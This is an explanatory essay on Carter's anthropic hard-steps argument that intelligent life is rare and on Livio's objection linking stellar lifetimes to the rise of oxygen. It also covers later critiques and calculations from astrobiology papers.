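# Livio's objection to Carter's argument that intelligent life is rare

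## What did Carter infer from the Sun's lifetime, and which premise did Livio reject?

In 1983 the theoretical physicist Brandon Carter argued in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* that civilizations like ours are probably very rare, even if planets like the Earth are common. Intelligent observers took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. Carter's premise was that nothing physical connects these durations, and he inferred from their closeness that evolution normally needs far longer than a star lasts to produce intelligence. The astrophysicist Mario Livio has argued since 1990 that the durations may be connected, because a star's light may affect how fast life on its planets can advance. If so, we could infer nothing from their closeness about how rare intelligence is.

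The question belongs partly to astrobiology and partly to anthropic reasoning, which concerns what we can infer from evidence we could collect only because we exist. Carter introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, but by 1983 he regretted it and thought "self-selection principle" might have been a better name.

### Two durations and three cases

Carter estimated that evolution had taken roughly 4 billion years so far, to within a few tens of per cent, and that the Sun's stellar lifetime, the time it spends steadily burning hydrogen, was 10 billion. (The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and he later rounded his figure up to nearly 5 billion. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) We therefore appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. He remarked in a later essay, *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007), that if evolution had been slower by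 a modest factor of two, our civilization would never have existed.

He then introduced a third quantity, the intrinsic evolution time, which is the average time intelligence would take to evolve on a planet like ours if nothing cut the process short. Nobody has measured it. The time evolution took on Earth may differ greatly from this average, just as one lottery winner's wait may differ greatly from the average wait. Carter compared the intrinsic evolution time with the stellar lifetime and considered three cases.

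If the average time intelligence takes to evolve were much shorter than a star's lifetime, say a hundred million years, intelligence would be common and would usually appear while its star was young. On Earth it appeared when the Sun was middle-aged. Carter could think of no particular reason for such a long delay, so he took it as rather convincing evidence that the average is not that short.

If the average is instead about equal to the stellar lifetime, our date of arrival is unsurprising, but Carter set this middle case aside before he turned to the evidence. Evolution is slow because living systems are complicated, and stars burn slowly because gravity is weak. The two processes, he wrote, "have nothing directly to do with each other". Their durations would be nearly equal only by coincidence, so he would take this case seriously only if there were convincing evidence against both of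 the others.

In the long case, the average time intelligence takes to evolve is much longer than the stellar lifetime, so on nearly every planet the star dies first. Carter argued that our own existence doesn't count against this case, even though intelligence on Earth would have had to evolve far faster than average. He attributed the apparent conflict to a selection effect, a bias in what we observe that arises because observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. He illustrated selection effects with an investigator who sets a trap in a barn to find out whether mice or rats are taking the wheat. The investigator catches a mouse, but this doesn't settle the question, because the trap is too small for a rat and the catch would have been a mouse under either theory.

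We are in a similar position, because observers can exist only where evolution finished within the star's lifetime. They also have no reason to expect that it finished early in that lifetime. If evolution takes a trillion years on average, finishing within 10 billion is already exceptionally lucky, and finishing within 100 million would be even luckier. So if evolution usually takes much longer than a star lasts, observers should expect their own evolution to have taken a time comparable to their star's lifetime, as ours did.

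According to Carter, the intrinsic evolution time is long because evolution had to pass one or more hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition that intelligence requires, and the average wait for it is long compared with the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter compared it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen. He called these steps "critical" in 1983, and the terms "difficult" and "hard" came later, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024).

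Carter thought the argument was rather strong evidence but not conclusive, and in 1983 he called it "essentially probabilistic". It concerns intelligent life rather than life in general, and in his later essay he allowed that primitive life may be relatively common.

### Where the independence assumption enters

Carter's independence assumption is that the stellar lifetime and the intrinsic evolution time have no physical connection. He needs it only to dismiss the middle case, and a small calculation shows how much depends on that dismissal. In the simplest form of his 1983 model, intelligence requires a single random event with a constant chance per year. If the average wait is T, the chance that the event has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). For a star that lasts 10 billion years, this formula gives the following results.

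| Intrinsic evolution time (billion years) | Planets on which intelligence appears before the star dies | Share of those on which it appears between 4 and 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically all | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | practically all | 1.2% |
| 5 | 86% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 63% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The last column gives the probability of our observation after allowing for the selection effect. That probability is negligible if intelligence takes 100 million years on average to appear. It is low for an average of 1 billion years, but not low enough to exclude that average. From 5 billion years upwards the probabilities are almost the same, so we cannot infer from our date of arrival whether intelligence appears on most suitable planets or on one in a hundred. Carter's conclusion that it is rare rests instead on his prior judgement that the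 middle case is improbable.

How improbable such a match is depends on the range of values the intrinsic evolution time could take. Suppose every power of ten is equally likely. The average roughly matches the Sun's lifetime if it is between 3 and 30 billion years, a range one power of ten wide. Carter thought it "by no means implausible" that the average might be ten billion times the stellar lifetime, or 10²⁰ years. The range from 30 billion years to that figure spans about nine and a half powers of ten. Since the observation fits both ranges about equally well, the odds are nine or ten to one that the average is above 30 billion years. If the upper limit is a trillion years, the odds fall to about three to two. Nobody knows what the upper limit should be, or whether counting powers of ten is the right way to express our ignorance.

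Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, challenged Carter by asking how many orders of magnitude the middle region covers and whether outside constraints limit the values the timescales can take. They also argued that it is a mistake to reject the middle case even if no causal link exists, because coincidences between unrelated quantities are everywhere. One of their examples comes from the cosmologist James Peebles, who noted that his own body's luminosity per unit mass is close to the theoretical maximum for a star. Such examples are a weaker objection than the question about the range, because anyone who compares enough pairs of numbers will find some that match. Carter also never denied that coincidences happen, only that we should bet on one in advance.

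### Livio's objection

Livio replied that the independence assumption may be false. On a lifeless planet, starlight provides a hundred to a thousand times as much energy as any other source that could drive chemistry, so the star could well affect how quickly life develops. His worked example is the build-up of oxygen and of ozone, which shields land from ultraviolet radiation. He compares the stellar lifetime with the biological timescale, the time life needs on a given planet to reach a stated stage, which he takes to be the appearance of land life. Suppose this timescale grows more than proportionally with the stellar lifetime. Life would then reach land early in the lifetime of a short-lived star, but a sufficiently long-lived star would die before that happened. Since long-lived stars are also more numerous, most planets that ever have land life would orbit stars close to the limit,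 where the two durations are nearly equal. The Earth would be a typical example, and we could not infer from the near-equality that civilizations are rare.

Livio and Arik Kopelman first published the idea in *Nature* in 1990, as "Life and the Sun's Lifetime". Livio gave the fullest version in a 1999 *Astrophysical Journal* paper, *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, where he named independence as the "one crucial assumption" behind Carter's conclusion. He meant the model only to show that a link could exist, and he called Carter's conclusion "at best premature" rather than false. He also said that if planets around similar stars differed enormously in their biological timescales, the link would be too loose to matter and Carter's argument would stand.

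Livio has kept to that position. In a later survey, *Cosmology and life*, he called Carter's argument "quite powerful and not easily refutable" and his own calculation a toy model. Livio (2018), in *How Special Is the Solar System?*, again declined to claim a complete refutation, and added that even a complete one would not show that other civilizations exist. Ćirković and colleagues go further, writing that Carter's argument is "doomed" if the two timescales are not independent. That is an overstatement, because even a proven link between them could rule out the case in which intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts only if the link were tight and governed the time to intelligence.

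### Wilson's criticism, and a reply

The philosopher Patrick Wilson had disputed Carter's reasoning in 1994, whereas Livio accepts its form and disputes a physical premise. According to Livio's 2018 account, Wilson began by separating three timescales that are easy to confuse: the stellar lifetime, the time evolution took on Earth, and the intrinsic evolution time. We know the first two roughly but have no idea of the third.

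This distinction also matters for reading Livio, because he uses one symbol for both the time life took on Earth and the time it typically takes. His link also concerns the wait for land life, while Carter's premise is about the average wait for intelligence. Even if a star determines when animals can leave the sea, intelligence might still take a trillion years on average to evolve after that.

Wilson mainly objects that one case cannot fix the intrinsic evolution time. Being able to estimate roughly the arrival date on a given planet from the average does not mean that we can infer the average from the date on one planet. This is right as far as it goes, and the table shows that an arrival after 4 or 5 billion years fits averages of 10 billion and 1,000 billion years equally well.

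The opening pages of Carter's 1983 paper contain the materials for a good reply. Carter needs only to compare hypotheses about the average time intelligent life takes to evolve, and he can do that from a single observation. Under Bayes' rule, which he sets out there, we multiply the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of what we saw under each. In the single-event model, our date of arrival is more than 10¹⁶ times as probable if the average is 1,000 billion years as it is if the average is 100 million. No plausible prior preference for the shorter average would outweigh that factor, provided nothing external delayed evolution. A single case can therefore rule out very short averages, though it still leaves an enormous range possible.

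The reply does not answer another of Wilson's points, that Carter's division into "much shorter", "about equal" and "much longer" leaves out averages that are less than the stellar lifetime but not much less. An average of 5 billion years, for example, gives our observation a probability of 9.4%, practically as high as any value in the "much longer" case, and would put intelligence on six planets in seven. Carter could answer that such values fall in a narrow range and are as suspect as exact equality, but that answer again depends on the independence assumption.

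Wilson also argued that the two durations, which differ by a factor of two, don't match closely enough for a very long intrinsic time to be a good explanation. This objection is weaker, because with one hard step the rare successes are spread almost evenly across the star's lifetime, and about half of them come before the midpoint. The objection would be stronger only if there were many hard steps.

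### Carter's answer to Livio

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter responded to the oxygen argument, citing both the 1990 and the 1999 papers. He treated it as a claim about when conditions became suitable for intelligence. If large animals need oxygen that the Earth lacked until roughly the last billion years, those conditions began less than a billion years ago. We would then have evolved soon after they began, with most of the Sun's remaining lifetime still ahead, and the short case would again be possible. An oxygen shortage is the kind of reason for delay that Carter had been unable to think of in 1983.

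Carter had two answers. First, favourable conditions may last only about another billion years, because the ageing Sun will overheat the Earth. That would put us near the middle of a shorter window and restore the original puzzle. Second, he found it "rather difficult" to explain the late rise of oxygen astrophysically. He thought it more plausible that living things had caused it, and that the rise was itself a hard step or the immediate result of one.

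The shorter window does not refute Livio's point, since a delay that varies from star to star could still make near-equality common. The claim about what raised the oxygen is a stronger objection, because Livio's example works only if starlight controls the timing. In 2018 Livio accepted that most of the Earth's oxygen came from living things. He still thought ultraviolet light played a role in an early stage, before biology took over, and that this stage may have lasted more than a billion years.

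## How could a star's light set the pace of life on its planets?

In Livio's 1999 model, ultraviolet light has two opposite effects on a planet. Wavelengths of 2000–3000 Å (200–300 nanometres) kill cells on dry land. Shorter wavelengths, from 1000 to 2000 Å, split water vapour and release oxygen, which can form a protective ozone layer. Cool stars emit little of this shorter-wavelength light, so their planets stay unprotected for longer. Cool stars also live longer, so the model links longer stellar lifetimes to slower development of life.

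### From ultraviolet light to land life

Nucleic acids such as DNA absorb ultraviolet light most strongly at 2600–2700 Å, and proteins at 2700–2900 Å. Absorption in these bands is highly lethal to all known cells. Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, is the only likely atmospheric gas that absorbs efficiently between 2000 and 3000 Å. Livio therefore adopted Lloyd Berkner and Lauriston Marshall's 1965 suggestion that life could not appear on land until there was enough ozone to absorb this light.

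Light that enters the atmosphere with intensity I₀ gets through with intensity I₀e^(−kx), where k measures how strongly the gas absorbs and x is the length of the light's path through it. If one layer of gas lets through a tenth of the light, a layer twice as thick lets through only a hundredth, so protection improves quickly once ozone starts to accumulate.

Ozone forms from ordinary oxygen, and Livio divided the rise of oxygen on Earth into two phases. In the first, which lasted about 2.4 billion years, light at 1000–2000 Å split water vapour and brought oxygen to roughly 0.001 of the present atmospheric level (PAL). In the second, which took another 1.6 billion years, oxygen rose to about 0.1 PAL, with enough ozone to make the land safe. In the model, the Earth's biological timescale is the total of the two phases, 4 billion years.

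Livio assumed that the length of the first phase is inversely proportional to the intensity of the starlight that splits water, so the phase lasts twice as long on a planet that receives half as much of this light.

According to Rutten (1969), Berkner and Marshall insisted that a self-regulating mechanism would hold oxygen from this process at 0.001 PAL and that no inorganic process could raise it further. Livio's first phase ends at that level, so his second phase needs living things that produce oxygen, and nothing in the model shows that their progress depends on ultraviolet light. The oxygen level needed for an ultraviolet shield is also uncertain. Catling and Zahnle (2003) put it at 0.2–0.6% of the air, whereas Livio's 0.1 PAL is about 2%. With the lower threshold, a planet would have its shield earlier, and something else might then be delaying life on land.

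### What the formula gives for particular stars

A star's fuel supply is roughly proportional to its mass M, and the star burns that fuel at a rate proportional to its luminosity. Luminosity grows as about M^3.45, so a star's lifetime τ* falls with mass, as about M^−2.45. The Sun's lifetime is 10 billion years, so for other stars τ* ≈ 10¹⁰(M/M☉)^−2.45 years, where M☉ is the Sun's mass.

To find how much water-splitting light each kind of star provides, Livio also used a relation between mass and radius, and measurements of the fraction of their light that stars emit between 1000 and 2000 Å. The calculation comes from his 1990 paper with Kopelman. It gives

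τl/τ* ≈ 0.4(τ*/τ☉)^1.7

where τl is the biological timescale, τ* the stellar lifetime and τ☉ the Sun's lifetime. If one star lives twice as long as another, land life on its planets takes about 6.5 times as long to appear, and the ratio of the two durations is about 3.2 times as high.

Livio did not work the formula out for particular stars. The values below and the other checks in the rest of this section are new calculations.

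| Mass of star (Sun = 1) | Stellar lifetime τ* (billion years) | Biological timescale τl (billion years) | Ratio τl/τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 24.0 | 42 | 1.8 |

These masses roughly cover the stars that Livio considered suitable for life, from the somewhat hotter F5 stars to the middle of the K class, which is cooler than the Sun. Around the heaviest of these stars, land life appears after 0.7 billion years and has more than 4 billion years left. A star of 0.8 solar masses dies at about the time the land becomes safe, and one of 0.7 solar masses dies long before then.

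The ratio would rise much more gently if the exponent of 1.7 describes planets at a fixed distance from their stars. Livio stated the dependence "for a given planetary size and orbit", but a planet of a faint star has to orbit closer in to keep its water liquid, and there it receives more ultraviolet light. Correcting for this would remove the effect of total luminosity and leave only the effect of the star's colour. The ratio would then grow as about τ*^0.3, reaching only 0.47 at 0.8 solar masses and 1 at about 0.28 solar masses, among the red dwarfs.

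### Why a ratio near 1 would be typical

Land life can appear only where the ratio is below 1, because otherwise the star dies first. The ratio rises with stellar lifetime, and longer-lived stars are more numerous, so Livio expected most qualifying stars to be close to this limit. Most observers would then find the near-equality that Carter noticed. Sandora (2019) calls this the "bated breath" model in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*.

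Livio supported the claim about the numbers of stars with the Salpeter distribution, a standard description of how many stars form at each mass. The number of stars per unit of mass falls as M^−2.35, so light stars are much more common than heavy ones. He concluded from this that the distribution of stellar lifetimes grows roughly in proportion to the lifetime, τ*.

That is right only if we count stars per unit of mass, which gives τ*^0.96. But his argument is about the number of stars at each lifetime, and equal steps in mass do not correspond to equal steps in lifetime. If we count the stars in each doubling of lifetime, the number grows more slowly, as τ*^0.55. The number per billion years of lifetime falls, as τ*^−0.45, so there are about two-thirds as many stars with lifetimes between 16 and 17 billion years as between 6 and 7 billion.

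The conclusion still holds after this correction, but in a weaker form. Among stars from 0.8 to 1.3 solar masses, the median ratio is about 0.43, close to the Earth's 0.4. About 43% of these stars have a ratio above 0.5, and only 15% have one below 0.2. Most ratios are therefore within a factor of four of 1, though they don't cluster as close to 1 as Livio's argument suggests.

This result depends partly on excluding heavy stars. If planets of stars above 1.3 solar masses could also have land life, the median would fall to about 0.12. The age of the universe has a smaller effect. By the formula, land life takes more than 13.8 billion years to appear on planets of stars below about 0.83 solar masses, so none of them can have it yet, and no observer today could find a ratio above 0.87. Livio and Kopelman noted in 1990 that low-mass stars may be unable to support life at present, according to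 *Does the evolution of complex life depend on the stellar spectral energy* (Haqq-Misra, 2019).

### Why the ratio has to cross 1 among Sun-like stars

In his 2018 survey, Livio wrote that his conclusion does not depend on the precise form of the relation, as long as the ratio rises with stellar lifetime. This claim is too strong, because the size of the ratio also matters.

Suppose the factor in the formula were 0.001 instead of 0.4. The ratio would rise just as steeply, but land life on a planet of a star like the Sun would appear after only 10 million years. The ratio would reach 1 only for stars of about 0.19 solar masses, which live some 580 billion years. If red dwarfs are unsuitable for life, every observer would find that life had taken a tiny fraction of the star's lifetime to appear. If red dwarfs are suitable, most observers might find a ratio near 1, but they would live around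 red dwarfs. Neither case explains why the Earth, which orbits a G star, has a ratio of 0.4.

The factor of 0.4 is the Earth's 4 billion years divided by the Sun's 10 billion. Livio did not derive it from the chemistry of atmospheres, and he acknowledged in 2018 that calibrations have to rely solely on the Earth. His model therefore assumes that the ratio crosses 1 among Sun-like stars. With that assumption, it explains why observers usually find the two durations nearly equal. But it doesn't explain why the ratio should cross 1 there, when an ozone layer might have taken a million years or a trillion to form.

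The crossing falls between 0.7 and 1.3 solar masses only if the factor is between about 0.23 and 3. Land life on a planet of a Sun-like star would then typically need between 2.3 and 30 billion years. This is almost the same as the range of 3 to 30 billion years in Carter's middle case, which he dismissed as a coincidence, so a link between starlight and oxygen does not by itself make that coincidence much less surprising. Livio's explanation would be much stronger if someone could calculate the factor from physics and chemistry without using the date of land life on Earth.

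Sandora came closer to doing this, with a related process in which ultraviolet light breaks up methane and water and the hydrogen escapes to space, leaving the planet richer in oxygen. The calculation compares the size of the atmosphere with the supply of photons energetic enough to drive hydrogen off, and assumes that about one hydrogen ion escapes per photon. The time this takes equals the star's lifetime at about 0.66 solar masses, not far from the 0.8 in Livio's model. This is weak evidence that the crossing belongs among stars not much smaller than the Sun, because the calculation uses an atmosphere like the Earth's and several rough approximations, and a modest error in any of them would move the crossing.

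Sandora also considered the absorption of oxygen by rocks, which does not depend on starlight. Oxygen can accumulate on a young planet only after its rocks have absorbed all they can. This takes the same time around every star, so it is a smaller fraction of a longer-lived star's lifetime. If both processes contribute equally, every planet gains its oxygen before its star dies. The limit at low masses then disappears, so Livio no longer has a reason to expect a ratio near 1. In Sandora's model, the limit remains only if the rocks alone would take about 18 stellar lifetimes or longer to absorb all they can.

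The position of the crossing also depends on constants of nature such as the strength of gravity. Sandora asked what observers would find if there were many universes with different constants. With the hydrogen-escape process, about half of the observers in our universe would find a ratio above 0.2, but only about 5% of observers across all universes would. This is evidence against Livio's explanation only for someone who accepts that the other universes exist and that Sandora's way of counting observers in them is right. For everyone else, the result still shows that the crossing can easily be far from Sun-like stars even if the ratio rises.

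### How steep and how tight the link must be

One of Livio's reservations about his toy model was that the different phases in the rise of oxygen may depend on the star in different ways. If only the first phase varies with ultraviolet light, and the second always takes 1.6 billion years because it depends on living things, the ratio is almost flat for stars heavier than the Sun, at 0.36 to 0.40. It rises to 0.70 at 0.8 solar masses and exceeds 1 below about 0.72 solar masses. There is still a lower limit on the star's mass, but the ratio no longer rises steadily as mass falls across the whole range, as Livio's argument requires.

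Haqq-Misra proposed a different link, in which complex life requires a planet to receive a certain total amount of useful light. Useful light means wavelengths from 2000 Å, below which radiation may be of no use to life or may even harm it, to 12,000 Å, about the longest that solar cells can exploit. The Earth has received about 1.7 × 10³⁴ joules of it over its history. A planet that orbits a star of mass M and receives the same total power as the Earth would need about 4.57 × e^(4(1 − M/M☉)) billion years to receive this amount. This gives about 10 billion years for a star of 0.8 solar masses and 15 billion for one of 0.7.

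In this model too, complex life takes longer to develop around longer-lived stars, but the effect is too weak to support Livio's argument. Dividing these times by the stellar lifetimes used above gives a ratio of 0.26 at 1.3 solar masses, 0.46 for the Sun and 0.59 at 0.8 solar masses. The ratio peaks at about 0.65, so every star lives long enough for complex life to develop. Stars below about 0.7 solar masses lack complex life in this model only because the universe is still too young.

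Haqq-Misra then counted only ultraviolet light, from 2000 to 4000 Å. This changed the 4 in the exponent to a 7, and the ratio crossed 1 at about 0.82 solar masses, close to where Livio's does. So whether there is a limit depends on which wavelengths control the pace of evolution, and nobody knows which ones do. Haqq-Misra also calibrated the model on the Earth, and wrote that its assumption of simple proportionality is "almost certainly false".

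The link must also be tight, as Livio conceded. Planets differ in their oceans, volcanoes and rocks, so even those orbiting identical stars would gain oxygen at different times. We can roughly judge how much scatter is too much from the formula, in which the ratio changes by a factor of 13 between 1.3 and 0.7 solar masses. If biological timescales around identical stars vary by a factor of two or three, the star still largely determines whether land life appears in time. If they vary by a factor of a thousand, differences between planets outweigh those between stars. Land life could then typically take far longer to appear than a star lasts, and the few planets with it would be the lucky exceptions that Carter described. We know of only one planet with land life, so we cannot measure the scatter.

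The cosmologist John Barrow, with Frank Tipler, had earlier assessed Carter's argument favourably. In his lecture on the new model, *Cosmology and the Origin of Life*, Barrow (1998) accepted that it offered a possible link but saw "obvious weak links" in it. An ozone layer would be necessary for life on land but not sufficient. He gave the Moon as an example of another condition, because it keeps the tilt of the Earth's axis nearly constant and so protects the climate from erratic changes. Since many such accidents have nothing to do with the star's lifetime, he thought the link might be a minor factor. Livio later used the same example, but added that life elsewhere might reach complexity by other routes that need fewer accidents.

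### When civilizations would appear

Livio ended the 1999 paper by estimating when civilizations are likely to appear if they are not extremely rare. He considered only carbon-based life and assumed that it typically starts around the time when stars are producing carbon fastest.

Most of the carbon in interstellar gas comes from stars of about one to eight solar masses. Near the end of their lives, these stars shed their outer layers, which form glowing shells called planetary nebulae, so Livio used the formation rate of these nebulae as a measure of carbon production. Lev Yungelson ran simulations for him that started from an estimate of how fast stars had formed throughout cosmic history and followed those stars, most of them in pairs, through their lives. Carbon production peaked up to about a billion years after star formation did, then declined more slowly, because many stars formed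 around the peak were still reaching the ends of their lives.

The peak came when the universe was about 5.6 billion years old, according to the cosmological figures Livio used. He then added the time needed to develop intelligence, which he assumed was comparable to the star's lifetime. If that took as long as it did on Earth, civilizations would appear when the universe was about 10 billion years old. This wait is very uncertain, because in his formula the wait for land life alone ranges from 0.7 billion years for a star of 1.3 solar masses to 17.5 billion years for one of 0.8. The date would also be earlier if stars had formed as fast in the young universe as they did later, which astronomers had not settled at the time.

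## Does oxygen rise more slowly around longer-lived stars?

Livio's argument works only if the time oxygen takes to rise grows faster than the stellar lifetime. Otherwise, the ratio of the two durations will stay level or fall as lifetimes increase. Since 1999, geologists have revised the history of the Earth's oxygen, and astronomers have disagreed about whether oxygen rises later around longer-lived stars at all.

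### What raised the Earth's oxygen

Photosynthesis is the only significant source of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, and Livio accepts that photosynthesis supplied most of the oxygen. The air contained almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4–2.2 billion years ago, when the concentration rose permanently above 10⁻⁵ of its present level. For most of the next two billion years it stayed well below today's level. Most estimates of the minimum in that period are between 1% and 10% of the present level, but some are as low as 0.05%. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420–400 million years ago, about 91% of the way through the Earth's history to date.

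This record does not fit the first phase of Livio's model, in which starlight splits water vapour for 2.4 billion years and brings oxygen to 0.001 PAL. The phase ends close to the time of the Great Oxidation Event, but until then the air held less than a hundredth of the oxygen he assumed, and photosynthesis supplied the rise that followed. So the process whose speed he tied to starlight did not raise the Earth's oxygen as he described.

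A star could still affect the date in other ways. Photosynthesis adds oxygen to the air, while rocks, volcanic gases and methane remove it, and oxygen accumulates only when the supply exceeds these losses. Researchers disagree about how long this took after photosynthesis began to produce oxygen. If it took only about 100,000 years, as some argue, the date of the Great Oxidation Event depended on when oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved. If it took hundreds of millions of years, something must have gradually reduced the losses. One candidate is the slow cooling of the Earth's interior, which changed its volcanoes and crust and would proceed at the same pace around any star. Another is the escape of hydrogen to space, which depends on the star's ultraviolet light.

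### How much ultraviolet light small stars emit

Lingam and Loeb (2017), in *Is Life Most Likely Around Sun-like Stars?*, assumed that ultraviolet light did control the rise of oxygen, and estimated how long the rise would take around other stars. They measured this light by a star's emission in the Lyman-alpha line of hydrogen, at 1216 Å, which causes at least about half of the splitting of water and methane. They took 2.2 billion years as the oxygenation time for the Sun, based on the date of the Great Oxidation Event, and scaled it to other stars using observed Lyman-alpha emission.

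The result reverses Livio's trend. The visible surface of a cool star emits very little light at such short wavelengths, but in small stars the chromosphere, a hotter, thinner layer above the surface, emits a great deal. The oxygenation time falls to 680 million years at 0.6 solar masses, 140 million at 0.3 and 11 million at 0.1. Lingam and Loeb concluded that oxygen would rise about 100 times faster around red dwarfs than around the Sun. When they left out the chromospheres, they recovered Livio's trend, and only stars above about 0.67 solar masses lasted long enough for oxygen to rise.

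The reversal extends well into the range of stars Livio's argument concerned, from F5 to the middle of the K class. This matters because a result for red dwarfs alone would not count against his argument. The table applies both of Lingam and Loeb's relations to stars with masses in his range and divides the results by the stellar lifetimes used earlier.

| Mass of star (Sun = 1) | Oxygenation time as a share of stellar lifetime, chromosphere included | The same, chromosphere left out |
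|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

When chromospheres are included, the ratio is highest for stars like the Sun and falls steeply among K stars. No star comes close to dying before oxygen rises, so Livio would have no reason to expect most observers to find a ratio near 1.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Lingam and Loeb had few measurements for stars heavier than the Sun, used slowly rotating stars for the lighter ones, and ignored changes in a star's emission as it ages. The direction of the trend among K stars is probably more reliable than the exact figures, because it follows from observed emission. But the trend matters only if this light controlled the rise of oxygen. Lingam and Loeb acknowledged that if it did not, the causes would lie in the planet, and nobody could calculate the oxygenation time from the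 star's properties.

The same emission explains why Sandora, using a similar process, reached the opposite result, with a limit at about 0.66 solar masses. He assumed that every star emits 20 times as many energetic photons as a perfect radiator (an idealised body whose light depends only on its temperature). At these energies, a perfect radiator at 3,000 K emits less than a hundred-millionth as much light per unit of area as one at the Sun's temperature. Multiplying by 20 still leaves red dwarfs with almost none, contrary to what astronomers observe. Sandora's limit is close to the one Lingam and Loeb found without chromospheres, and probably has the same cause.

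Sandora's figures also show that we can learn little about the mechanism from the Earth's ratio. If life needs light much like the Sun's, observers in our universe would find an average ratio of 0.24 if hydrogen escape controls the rise of oxygen, and 0.22 if absorption by rocks does. The Earth's ratio, which he put at about 0.2, fits either.

Ultraviolet light may also matter before photosynthesis begins. Lingam and Loeb considered the possibility that light of 2000–4000 Å drove the chemistry that led to life. Small stars provide less of this light, so if life took 200 million years to appear on Earth, it would take 7.4 billion years on a planet orbiting a star of 0.3 solar masses. The stream of particles from such a star would strip away the planet's atmosphere in about 3.2 billion years. The smallest stars could then lack complex life even though oxygen would rise quickly around them.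 These stars are far less massive than the ones Livio considered. Between 0.7 and 1 solar mass, life would start at most a few hundred million years later than on Earth, which is too short a delay to restore his trend.

### Light for photosynthesis

If living things supplied the oxygen, the light they can use may matter more than the light that splits water. Haqq-Misra compares two hypotheses about how long complex life takes to evolve. Under the equal evolutionary time hypothesis, it takes about as long around any star as it did on Earth, so the ratio falls as stellar lifetimes increase. Under the proportional evolutionary time hypothesis, it takes longer around longer-lived stars. Haqq-Misra's formula for the proportional hypothesis, based on total useful light, gives a ratio that levels off at about 0.65, below Livio's cut-off.

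He also tried counting only light of 4000–7000 Å, the range that drives photosynthesis on Earth, which changes the 4 in the formula's exponent to a 5. The ratio is then 0.19 at 1.3 solar masses, 0.46 for the Sun and 0.86 at 0.7, and it peaks just above 1 at about half a solar mass. Of the calculations based on photosynthesis, this one supports Livio most, because the ratio does rise towards 1 across his range of stars.

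A simpler calculation, which treats stars as perfect radiators and gives each planet the same total power as the Earth, yields a much weaker effect. Light of 4000–7000 Å makes up about 37% of the output of a star at the Sun's temperature and 26% at 4,400 K, a typical temperature for a star of 0.7 solar masses. A planet of the smaller star therefore gets about 70% as much light for photosynthesis, and would need 1.4 times as long to receive the same amount. Haqq-Misra's formula gives 4.5 times, partly because he placed each planet at a distance that suits the star's average brightness over its whole life, and stars are fainter than average when young. The star of 0.7 solar masses lives 2.4 times as long as the Sun, so if oxygen took only 1.4 times as long to rise, the ratio would fall.

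Even that delay may be an overestimate. On Earth, nutrient supply limits photosynthesis more than light does. If the same is true on a planet orbiting a K star, 30% less light might hardly slow oxygen production.

### Two answers for one red dwarf

Light must become the limiting factor around sufficiently cool stars. Two papers from January 2026 reach opposite conclusions about one of the coolest, TRAPPIST-1, a red dwarf with 9% of the Sun's mass. Its planet TRAPPIST-1e is nearly as large as the Earth and may be warm enough for liquid water. Both papers address when a planet like the Earth would gain oxygen in that orbit.

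In *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life on Late M-Star Exoplanets*, Soliz and Welsh (2026) calculated that the planet TRAPPIST-1e gets only 0.9% as much light for photosynthesis as Earth. They assumed that oxygen-producing photosynthesis began on Earth 700 million years before the Great Oxidation Event. If that delay is inversely proportional to the light, it would be about 63 billion years on TRAPPIST-1e.

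Soliz and Welsh thought it unrealistic to assume that oxygen production is proportional to light, because photosynthesis stops speeding up in bright light and then declines, while some microbes do well in dim light. They therefore compared how much oxygen several species produce at their preferred brightness and at the brightness of TRAPPIST-1e. Their best estimate of the time needed for oxygen to rise is 3 billion years, based on *Acaryochloris marina*, a bacterium that can also use far-red light. Estimates based on other species ranged from 1.4 to 8.7 billion years. The star is about 7.6 billion years old, so oxygen could have risen by now, but animals would need more than 10 billion years. They warned that this method might underestimate the times by a factor of up to 40.

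They nevertheless concluded that oxygen would probably never reach significant levels, because oxygen producers would have to compete with bacteria that photosynthesise without producing oxygen. Some of these bacteria can use infrared light out to about 11,000 Å, so around TRAPPIST-1 they would have 22 times as many photons available as the oxygen producers. They also probably evolved first. This argument is more speculative than the calculation of the light supply, because the bacteria would also need hydrogen sulphide, iron or similar substances, which they use in place of water.

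Jaziri, Carrasco and Charnay (2026) instead simulated the chemistry of the air in *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars*. Before the Great Oxidation Event, reactions with methane removed much of the Earth's oxygen. These reactions depend on short-lived fragments of molecules, which form mainly when ultraviolet light breaks up hydrogen peroxide near the ground. Ozone blocks that light, so once there is enough oxygen to form an ozone layer, the reactions remove less oxygen. More oxygen then accumulates and thickens the ozone layer, which reduces the losses further and causes a runaway rise in oxygen.

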